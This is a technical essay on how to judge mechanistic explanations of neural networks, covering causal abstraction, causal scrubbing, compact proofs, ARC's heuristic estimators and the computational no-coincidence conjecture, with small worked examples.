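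Keane's experiments on the 432-parameter AlgZoo network showed that the test can also exclude very little, leaving nearly the whole network on the list of relevant parts. Anyone can repeat such an experiment exactly because the network is software, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a part and how large an effect makes a part relevant.

### Four conditions on an explanation

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi build on this tradition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation of a neural network as mechanistic if it meets four conditions:

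- Model-level: it is about the network itself, not the system around it. A language model only returns probabilities for the next token, while the system may add prompts, tools and a rule for choosing tokens. An explanation based on reading a model's written chain of thought is about the system.
- Ontic: it refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" gives a chain of causes for a fallen pen, but there is no aether.
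- Causal-mechanistic: it goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. "All metals expand when heated" only states a law. A mechanistic explanation would add that hotter atoms vibrate more and so sit further apart.
- Falsifiable: some possible result would show it to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the other three terms one by one, but not this one.

The first condition is easy to check, but the second is much harder because the "features" in an explanation are usually patterns that a researcher has inferred across many units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there may be no clear test of whether such a feature is real. They rely instead on the argument that a scientific theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. By this argument, if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions on those activations have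 the expected effects, its features are probably real. The argument is reasonable, but it generalises from successful tests, which ARC does not allow.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation's intermediate values to closely match the network's activations at each layer, for inputs from a stated distribution. Matching the final outputs isn't enough. Outsiders can measure the match if the explanation is precise enough to run as a program, but they have to decide how close it must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this depends on the purpose, since a safety guarantee needs more precision than a rough attempt to steer the model.

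An explanation can meet these conditions and fail ARC's test, or pass the test and fail some of the conditions. ARC's account of how two AlgZoo units keep a running maximum seems to meet all four conditions as an explanation of those units, but ARC can't derive the network's accuracy from it. Cumulant propagation passes ARC's test but is arguably neither ontic nor causal, because its covariances describe how activations vary across many inputs. They are not present in any single run and do not cause that run's output.

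### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention replaces a rule with a fixed value. The network is the low-level model, L, whose variables are the activations of its units. The proposed algorithm is the high-level model, H.

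The researcher assigns each variable of H its own group of units and provides a map from the group's activations to the variable's value. No unit can belong to two groups, though some may belong to none. Together, the maps form a function τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. They also determine a function ω that translates interventions on whole groups of units into interventions on the algorithm's variables. H is a "constructive abstraction" of L if

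τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. The two results must always be the same.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to say whether the bits match in both of two pairs or differ in both. The algorithm has three steps: B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂, B₂ is 1 if x₃ = x₄, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ = B₂.

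The network's first hidden layer is

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If we write a for h₁ + h₂ and b for h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

The paper prints the 0.99 weights as positive, but they have to be negative for the network to work. B₁ corresponds to the units h₁ and h₂, and is 1 when they are equal. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. C is 1 when y is 0.

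The usual test is an interchange intervention, which runs the network on one input while holding some units at the values they take on another:

1. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The hidden units are (0, 0, 0, 1), y is 0.01, and C is 0.
2. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs, so B₁ is 0. Here h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.
3. We run the first input again with h₁ and h₂ from the second. In the algorithm, B₁ and B₂ are now both 0, so C should be 1.
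4. In the network, a and b are now both 1, so y is ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, and C is 1 as predicted.

The later layers use only a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. Checking the four combinations therefore proves that the network and the algorithm agree for every swap between binary inputs.

A network can give the right answer on every input and still fail this test. The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues includes a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

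½ [ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)].

The paper proposes an algorithm that decides which of two numbers is larger and then outputs that number. The first two ReLUs are meant to represent the decision. Suppose we run the network on (3, 1) but give those two ReLUs the values they have on (2, 5). The decision is now that the second number is larger, so the algorithm outputs 1. The network's three ReLUs are 0, 3 and 4, so it outputs 3.5. The algorithm is therefore not a valid abstraction of the network, although the paper presents it as one. Readers can find this mistake by hand because the definition is exact.

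Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Trained networks also tend to spread each variable over many units, so a method called distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of the activations that separates the variables. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes how the method rotates the activations from both inputs, swaps one part, rotates back and continues the run. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation but not the network. In a network trained to compare pairs, researchers could not find the algorithm in groups of individual units, but they found it after rotating the activations.

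Given the algorithm, the maps and a list of swaps, anyone can recompute the score, but the definition doesn't determine which algorithm is worth proposing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, "albeit this is not very useful".

### Swaps that should change nothing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced another such test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The researcher states which features of the input each part of the network depends on. A program then replaces each part's activations with those from another random input that has the same features. If the researcher is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

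In the network that compares pairs, h₁ and h₂ should matter only for whether the first pair matches. An input that begins 1, 0 and one that begins 0, 1 both have a first pair that differs. Swapping their values of h₁ and h₂ exchanges (1, 0) for (0, 1), which leaves a at 1 and the answer unchanged. The network that finds the larger number fails again. The first number is larger in both (3, 1) and (5, 1), but the first ReLU is 2 for (3, 1) and 4 for (5, 1). Replacing the 2 with the 4 changes the output for (3, 1) from 3 to 4.

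Anyone can rerun the replacements, but the researcher must decide how much loss of performance to tolerate. Some hypotheses also pass too easily. If the hypothesis is that every part of the network depends on the whole input, the only permitted replacement is the same input, so the output cannot change.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

If these tests identified how a network works, we might expect only one explanation to pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR: one is (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂), and another is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁). Looking inside the network ought to show which one it uses.

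The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly by themselves, and found 85. On average, each circuit's units could be labeled as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with their activations, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched them. Both algorithms fit with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways altogether.

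Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

Rival explanations also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Part of the problem may still be that XOR is too easy a task. It has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so the tests have few chances to separate rival explanations. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates.

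Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter tests might help. Unlike the usual accuracy score, full causal abstraction would require researchers to account for every part of the network, including the parts their explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough. In their experiments, this preference didn't single out one explanation, and one extra unit seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different account.

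They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motion in terms of different basic quantities. If several explanations all help people predict and control a network, perhaps nobody needs to choose between them. ARC can easily accept this reply because two different advice strings could both support accurate estimates. The reply is less useful to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network actually uses.

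### Maps that make any algorithm fit

The result also depends on which maps researchers allow. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which are linear, but causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without a linearity requirement, practically any algorithm fits any network that solves the same task.

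The theorem makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must have some state that leads to each possible output. The network must have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task. Roughly, the theorem holds because a layer that keeps all the information about the input also contains everything needed to run the algorithm. A complicated enough map can run the algorithm itself, then send each swap to a state that gives the required output.

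The experiments suggest that even the last assumption isn't necessary in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and then chooses one. With non-linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for models with random weights, which had not learned anything, so the algorithm must have come from the maps.

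A finding about where a network represents its variables also disappeared with more flexible maps. In networks trained to compare pairs, rotations fitted the algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps fitted it almost perfectly in every layer.

Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues (2025) answer that anyone who claims a system computes something must specify which class of mappings is allowed.

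They show why this matters with another circuit that compares pairs. One variable, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies it. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but a researcher can work this out, because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ = D₂. If this translation is allowed, the circuit implements the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, even though it never computes B₂ separately. To set B₁ by hand, a researcher would have to rewrite the rule for D₂ as well as fix D₁. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to say that this circuit implements the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable.

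The theorem would not apply if only linear maps were allowed, and some evidence supports that restriction. As the largest model in the experiments (410 million parameters) was trained, the score with linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. But the linear score was sometimes higher than that accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference for linear maps formally. A linear rule would also miss some real structure, since small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a non-linear way. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

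Another reply is to require that the map work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. This check is useful, but someone has to choose which new cases to try. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the choice of maps "must be decided on a case-by-case basis", which is also how ARC decides what counts as mechanistic.

### Proofs that are shorter than checking every input

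Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure an explanation by the guarantee it helps to prove. Each theorem gives a lower bound b on a network's accuracy. The proof consists of a program that computes b from the weights, a record of running it, and a mathematical argument that the program's output is a lower bound on accuracy for any network with the same architecture. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

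Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is enormous. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work, but that bound is uninformative. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a high bound with much less computation than checking every input.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each has a single attention head, which sets how much attention each number in the sequence gets. The researchers examined the weights and found that a model gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next number down, and then copies whatever it attends to. They wrote 102 kinds of proof that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows five of them.

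| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million sequences | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the model's paths separately ("cubic") | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern ("sub-cubic") | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variations | About 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention matrix | About 2 million | 31.6% |

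The cubic proof saves work by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover (10, 20, 50, 30), the program checks sequences made from 50, 30 and either 10 or 20. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right on all these simpler sequences, it must also be right on the original.

Shorter proofs must assume the worst case for more parts of the model, and the bound falls if those worst cases can't all occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total effect is always zero. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, allowing an effect of −10. Separating a part's average from its variations lets the proof treat most of that part's effect consistently, which raises the sub-cubic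 proof's bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer aspects of the model unexplained. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually higher for models that fitted the simplified attention pattern more closely, so a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee.

The main obstacle is error with no known structure. An explanation usually leaves out many small effects that look like noise. Suppose there are 100 of them, each adding or subtracting 0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Errors can grow even faster when several matrices are multiplied together. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless.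 They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate, and suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of the kind ARC studies.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends the method as a way to grade any causal explanation, whatever technique produced it. Later researchers applied it to networks that learn group operations, which are studied in abstract algebra. Gross and colleagues tested only one-layer models on a toy task and left larger models with MLP layers to future work.

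Outsiders can fully check a compact proof by reading the argument and running the program, but they have to judge for themselves whether the proof shows enough understanding. Surprise accounting adds its two amounts into one total, but there is no agreed way to combine a proof's length with its bound. The cubic proof guarantees more than the sub-cubic one but takes about 16 times as many operations, so neither is better on both measures.

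### Causes, proofs and induction

An audience member at Hilton's 2025 talk asked how ARC's idea of a mechanistic explanation differed from a more standard one, which the questioner associated with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Asked to summarise the standard idea, the questioner suggested a path through a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram of variables and arrows with no loops, extracted from the network's connections. Neither the questioner nor Hilton was sure that this summary was right. Hilton said that some of ARC's algorithms, such as the polynomial method, don't involve such graphs, though he added that there might be a DAG in there somewhere.

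Defining a mechanistic explanation as a path through a graph would not be enough, because an ordinary network is already a directed acyclic graph and almost every unit lies on some path from input to output. Causal abstraction improves on this by requiring the graph to correctly predict the effects of interventions. But neither definition covers how the researcher came to believe the graph was right.

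Causal abstraction requires agreement for every intervention, but Méloux and colleagues note that checking them all is often impractical, so researchers usually estimate the accuracy score from random inputs. The task of finding the largest of four numbers has 16.8 million inputs, which give about 280 trillion ordered pairs to swap. If 1,000 random swaps all agree with the algorithm, a researcher may conclude that nearly all the others would too. Winer's rule forbids that inference. Distributed alignment search adds a second inductive step because it fits the rotation to sampled swaps.

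A causal explanation doesn't have to depend on induction. In the small network that compares pairs, the weights show that four cases are enough to determine the result of every swap, so the explanation passes ARC's test. If someone had proposed the same algorithm with the same maps after trying 50 random swaps, the explanation would fail the test, because the same causal claim would then depend on induction.

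A proof doesn't infer anything about untested cases from tested ones. This is true even of the proof that involves no understanding of the network, because it checks all 16.8 million sequences. A proof's validity also doesn't depend on where the idea for it came from. Gross and colleagues found their explanation through ordinary experiments on one model, but the proofs would be just as valid if they had guessed it. ARC's estimators lack this guarantee because they may use advice that they can't verify.

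But a guaranteed bound can be a poor estimate. The cubic proof's bound of 95.3% is 4.6 percentage points below the models' average accuracy. For a model that is right 99.92% of the time, estimating accuracy from a single random run gives a typical error of about 2.8 points. By ARC's measure of accuracy, the proof is therefore a worse estimate than one run of the model, even though it takes 34 million operations.

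## Whether "inductive" can be made precise

ARC's test is not simple to apply, because we can't distinguish sampling from mechanistic estimates by whether they rest on proof. Sampling comes with a theorem about its errors, while most mechanistic estimates depend on assumptions that nobody has proved.

### A theorem on one side, a default on the other

In 1963, the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound on the error of a sample average. If N independent draws each give a value between 0 and 1, then for every t greater than zero

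P(|sample average − true average| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²).

With 100 draws, the chance that the estimate is off by 0.136 or more is at most 5%, and the chance that it is off by 0.2 or more is below 0.1%. The proof requires only that the draws are independent and that the range of the outputs is known. It doesn't require unseen inputs to resemble seen ones, so someone who samples can argue that the estimate is deductive too.

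One of ARC's own examples makes this objection look strong. When a function returned 1 on 100 checked inputs out of 2¹⁰⁰, the mechanistic estimate of its average was 8 × 10⁻²⁹. If the average were that low, the probability that 100 random inputs would all return 1 would be about 10⁻²⁸¹⁰. Unlike the sampling estimate, which a theorem supports, the mechanistic estimate relies only on a default.

Defaults can be badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues (2022) apply the presumption of independence to the equation a³ + b³ = c³, which has no solutions in positive whole numbers. Treating "is a sum of two cubes" and "is a cube" as independent gives an expected count of about three such solutions with a and b up to a million, and a probability of 1 that some solution exists.

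Even the case for trusting the presumption of independence is partly inductive. Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by giving more weight to methods that have predicted well. Christiano and colleagues expect such a system to learn to rely on heuristic arguments after they have worked, and they consider their own situation to be the same.

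The best reply to the objection about sampling is that Hoeffding's bound shows the estimate is probably close but doesn't explain why. The same bound holds for every circuit, so it can't reveal anything about a particular one. Christiano and colleagues argue that a proof's certainty is separate from its power to explain, so adding certainty to sampling doesn't turn it into an explanation.

Relying on an estimate from a sample also requires an assumption that Hoeffding's bound does not supply, although ARC does not make this point. The bound applies to random inputs before they are drawn. Once 100 inputs have been drawn, that batch is either representative or not, and anyone who relies on it is assuming that it is typical. No such bound holds for a fixed list of inputs, because someone could write a circuit that misbehaves everywhere except on that list.

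Defaults and sampling estimates change for different reasons. Mathematicians found an identity that turns any solution of a³ + b³ = c³ into a larger one, and showed that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there can't be any large ones, so the estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. A search up to a million had already found no solutions, which had only about a 5% chance of happening under the default estimate. This was some evidence of a mistake, but not enough to identify it.

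Unlike a sampling estimate, which changes with the outputs observed, a mechanistic estimate should change in response to reasons. To make that precise, someone would have to write rules for how a reason changes an estimate.

### Six properties and no estimator

Christiano and colleagues proposed six such rules in 2022. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. They want an estimator with these properties:

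- Constants: if Y is simply a number, the estimate is that number.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π).
- Respect for proofs: if there is a proof that Y is at least 0, some argument based on it keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever else Π contains.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- Presumption of independence: G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π), unless Π gives a reason to think that X and Y are related.

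Two of the six remain informal, because nobody has defined an "irrelevant" argument or a "reason" to think two quantities are related. By design, the list also doesn't require that arguments improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so this valid argument has made the estimate worse.

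Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. The table shows how three candidates fall short. The linear programming method, from Eric Neyman's 2024 work, lists the constraints that linearity and the given proofs place on the estimates, then searches for numbers that satisfy them all.

| Estimator | What it gets right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the best proven bounds | Stays within the bounds | Breaks linearity and ignores independence |
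| Covariance propagation with a list of pairs to track | Adds estimates correctly and presumes independence | Can give a square a negative mean |
| Linear programming, for circuits | Linearity and respect for proofs | Changes its estimates in response to uninformative arguments |

The midpoint method fails with as few as two unknown bits, A and B. If nobody can prove anything about them, it assigns probability 1/2 to each of the four combinations (both are 1, only A is, only B is, or neither is). These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur.

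None of the six properties mentions induction, but together they make it hard to accept inductive arguments, as Christiano and colleagues note about their own list. For example, let f be +1 or −1 depending on the first bit of the input. A short proof shows that the average of f is exactly 0, while an average over 100 random runs would typically be off by 0.1. An estimator that respects proofs therefore can't return the sample average here.

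A partial list of properties rules out fewer estimators. Many sets of numbers may satisfy the constraints in Neyman's linear program, and a variant of the program (not ARC's) could select the set closest to some sample averages. It would still have linearity and respect for proofs, but its estimates would depend on samples.

Christiano and colleagues also suggested judging estimators by examples. Each example would consist of a quantity, an informal argument that mathematicians find convincing, and the estimate it supports. An estimator would pass if some formal version of the argument produced roughly that estimate, and if adding misleading arguments could not shift the estimate far. Because a programmer could write the expected answers into an estimator, the researchers planned to keep a large private set of examples for testing. The test would measure whether an estimator reaches accepted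 conclusions, but the choice of examples would still depend on what mathematicians find convincing.

### Errors that an estimator can't predict

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a further property in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They start from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it can predict.

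Their running example is Y, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90, since a random digit averages 4.5. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

The property they call iterated estimation requires that, whenever Π′ is part of Π,

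G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In words, when an estimator has only Π′, its prediction of the estimate it will produce from all of Π must equal its current estimate. Before it receives the proof about √101, its prediction of its next estimate must be 90.

Error orthogonality is a stricter version. For any quantities X and Y, and any Π₁ and Π₂ that are both part of Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

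The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is the estimate of another quantity, X. The estimator's own estimate of their correlation must be zero. Otherwise, adding a multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y. The outer estimator must not use information beyond Π, because someone who has seen the proof about √101 can tell that an estimate of 90 made without it is probably 0.5 too low.

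Both properties awkwardly require the estimator to estimate its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat" by making the estimator recognise such questions and return G(Y | Π′). The properties are also hard to use in a search for an estimator, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code. Christiano and colleagues left open whether adding the two properties to linearity and respect for proofs rules anything out.

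They tried to avoid the self-reference by measuring errors over a distribution of problems. An estimator is "accurate" with respect to a predictor X if its error is uncorrelated with X across that distribution. This approach failed in two case studies. In one, they estimated the average product of many jointly normal variables, and found that computing the exact weights for combining two simple estimates by linear regression can be as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula.

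The other case study used the permanent of a matrix. A 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros has a permanent of 0. One simple estimate of the permanent is 3! times the product of the three row averages, and another uses the column averages instead. Both give 0. A cruder estimate uses the average of the whole matrix in place of each row average and gives 6 × (1/9)³, or about 0.008. Regression over random normal matrices gives the row and column estimates weights of about 0.87 each and the crude estimate a weight of about −0.30. The combined estimate is then about −0.002, although a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

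Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the crude one gives 0, the correct answer here, and never gives a negative answer for such matrices. But this estimate isn't "accurate" in the required sense. Christiano and colleagues also objected that the choice of distribution is arbitrary, and they didn't find a property that satisfied them. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher later called these detailed requirements "probably too specific" and thought ARC had focused on them too much.

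Solving the technical problems would not have separated induction from deduction, though the following argument is not ARC's. A good inductive reasoner can't predict its own errors either. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who has seen a circuit output TRUE once assigns a probability of 2/3 to the next output being TRUE. That probability rises to 3/4 if the next output is TRUE and falls to 1/2 if it is FALSE. Its expected new value is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as its current value. This reasoner generalises from observed outputs at every step and still satisfies the law that inspired iterated estimation.

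### Banning randomness or limiting updates

A definition might instead restrict how an estimator works. The simplest rule would forbid random numbers, but it would wrongly admit averages over a fixed batch of inputs and wrongly exclude the randomised Liouville estimator. Christiano and colleagues add that some fixed functions with random-looking outputs are strongly believed to choose inputs well enough for the average over them to approach the right answer for every circuit.

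A better rule, taken from the working test, would let each checked case correct only its own term in the average. Christiano and colleagues observe that the size of an inductive update, unlike that of a deductive one, also depends on how many cases came before and how they were chosen. An outsider could test for this by comparing how far the tenth and thousandth cases move a program's estimate.

But the limit excludes some good reasoning. When advice shows that only the first ten of 100 bits matter, one run determines the output for 2⁹⁰ inputs. ARC's work on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point in a network once, shows a smaller effect. After an estimator has examined one cycle, the links in that cycle are very slightly less common among the remaining cycles, so the estimator should adjust its estimate for those cycles. We could make an exception for changes that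 follow from structure, but then the rule would depend on "structure", which is no easier to define than "mechanistic".

The limit also allows misleading arguments. Suppose someone gives the Liouville estimator only the numbers for which λ is +1, about half of the 2³⁰. Each one moves the estimate by the permitted amount, and the estimate ends near 0.5 although the true average is close to 0. Christiano and colleagues discuss the general problem in their 2024 paper, using the example of an argument that computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones. They don't decide whether the estimator should have to account for the selection. They suggest that surprise accounting could at least identify such an argument as poor, because it penalises every computation the argument contains.

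### Allowing only certain steps

Formal proof systems list the steps they permit, and a definition of "mechanistic" could do the same. In the examples from 2022, the presumption of independence is the only step that isn't deductively valid. That suggests the list could contain just valid deductions and the presumption of independence.

Sampling can meet this standard, as a derivation that is not ARC's shows. Choose a fixed, random-looking batch of 1,000 inputs. For any input, let A be the event that the circuit outputs 1 and B the event that the input is in the batch. Nobody knows of a connection between A and B, so we presume that

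P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

The size of the batch gives P(B), and running the circuit on the batch gives P(A and B). Dividing P(A and B) by P(B) gives P(A), which equals the average output over the batch.

The derivation uses the presumption in the wrong direction. ARC uses estimates of P(A) and P(B) to estimate P(A and B). Here we measured P(A and B) and worked back to P(A). In Christiano and colleagues' causal analogy, this is reasoning backwards from effects. A rule that allowed only forward steps, from a circuit's definition to its consequences, would exclude sampling.

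It would also exclude steps that a good estimator needs. Suppose two bits in a circuit, A and B, are each 1 half the time, and a proof shows that a later gate, A AND B, never outputs 1. Then exactly one of the bits must be 1 on every input, so an estimator should raise the probability of A XOR B from 1/2 to 1. This step runs backwards, from a fact about a later gate to the relationship between two earlier bits, but linearity and respect for proofs require it. Christiano and colleagues themselves expect realistic reasoning to go in both directions.

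### Requiring parts that can't conspire

The other property Winer gives for mechanistic methods is that they use simple, independent pieces that can't combine in a coordinated way. This could also serve as a rule. Writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer says that many of ARC's algorithms build their estimates from subjectively uncorrelated terms. A single neuron doesn't qualify as a piece because it is correlated with other neurons and with its own behaviour on other inputs.

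Sampling itself seems to meet this requirement, a counterexample that Winer does not mention. A sample average is a sum of independent terms, one for each run, and Hoeffding's bound works because the errors in those terms are independent. Ruling that running an entire network isn't "simple" would exclude sampling, but it would also exclude the estimator that runs a circuit on all 1,024 settings of its ten relevant bits.

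The requirement also excludes explanations in which the parts work together. For example, the circuit that ARC used for surprise accounting outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs because its two halves always disagree. We could count both halves as one piece, but then we would need to limit the size of a piece, because otherwise the whole network would qualify.

Judges may not even agree about independence, since Winer accepts that reasonable people can disagree about subjective correlations. In Winer's example, one person might think that the truth of one conjecture in complexity theory makes a second conjecture more likely, and another person might not.

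### Advice that compresses the network

A rule about the advice might be easier to check than a rule about reasoning. In an appendix to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, Neyman and colleagues suggest that good advice could be a compressed version of the network. They call a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to the original program's length and then run it.

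ARC would first find an estimator that needs no advice for programs that nobody can compress in this way. For any other program, the advice would be the compressed version. The estimator would check that the compressed version rebuilds the original, then analyse the compressed version. Neyman and colleagues hope this works because any structure that would mislead the estimator should also allow a shorter description of the program.

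AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, shows why speed matters. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe the finished network completely, but using that description would require repeating the training. Winer therefore suggests that advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

Length by itself is also a poor measure of structure, since a random string can't be compressed but has no structure to explain. Winer prefers sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. For a random string, "all strings of this length" is enough, so its sophistication is very low. The hope is to describe a trained network as a typical member of some unusual set, so that methods for average cases would work on it.

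Compression is a useful definition of acceptable advice because anyone can run the short program and compare the result with the weights. But the definition doesn't restrict what the estimator does next, so an estimator could check the compression, rebuild the network and average 10,000 random runs.

The rule also excludes some advice that ARC accepts. In the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), pointing out the shared x₂ corrects the estimate but doesn't shorten the description of the circuit. The case is harder when a training algorithm selects unlucky weights from a million random candidates. Being one in a million could in principle save about 20 bits, but to use that saving, a program would have to work out which weights are that unlucky, which would take far longer than the rule allows. These counterexamples are not ARC's, and Neyman and colleagues present compression as a possible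 approach, not as a definition of explanation.

### A conjecture that avoids the word

ARC has also stated the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which doesn't need a definition of "mechanistic". It is about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of the same length so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has property Z if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

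A circuit without structure would satisfy Z only by an outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 1/2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so we would expect about 2ⁿ exceptions to Z. If the outputs were independent, the chance of having no exceptions would be about e^(−2ⁿ), which is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program V, which takes a circuit C and an advice string π and either accepts or rejects. "Efficient" means that its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the input. V must satisfy two conditions:

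- For every circuit with property Z, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V doesn't have to check a proof. It may wrongly accept some circuits without property Z, as long as these are rare among random circuits. The conjecture also doesn't need to ban sampling, because sampling could not distinguish a circuit with property Z from a typical random one. When n = 100, a typical random circuit has about one exception for every 10³⁰ inputs that end in 100 zeros, so any feasible number of runs would find none.

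The conjecture might be true for a reason unrelated to explanations. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then V could decide whether a circuit has property Z without any advice. Refuting the conjecture would therefore be very difficult, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks, which they consider closer to what matters in practice. This version requires a random network to behave like a random function, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they found that this happens exactly when the activation function is non-linear and averages zero over standard normal inputs.

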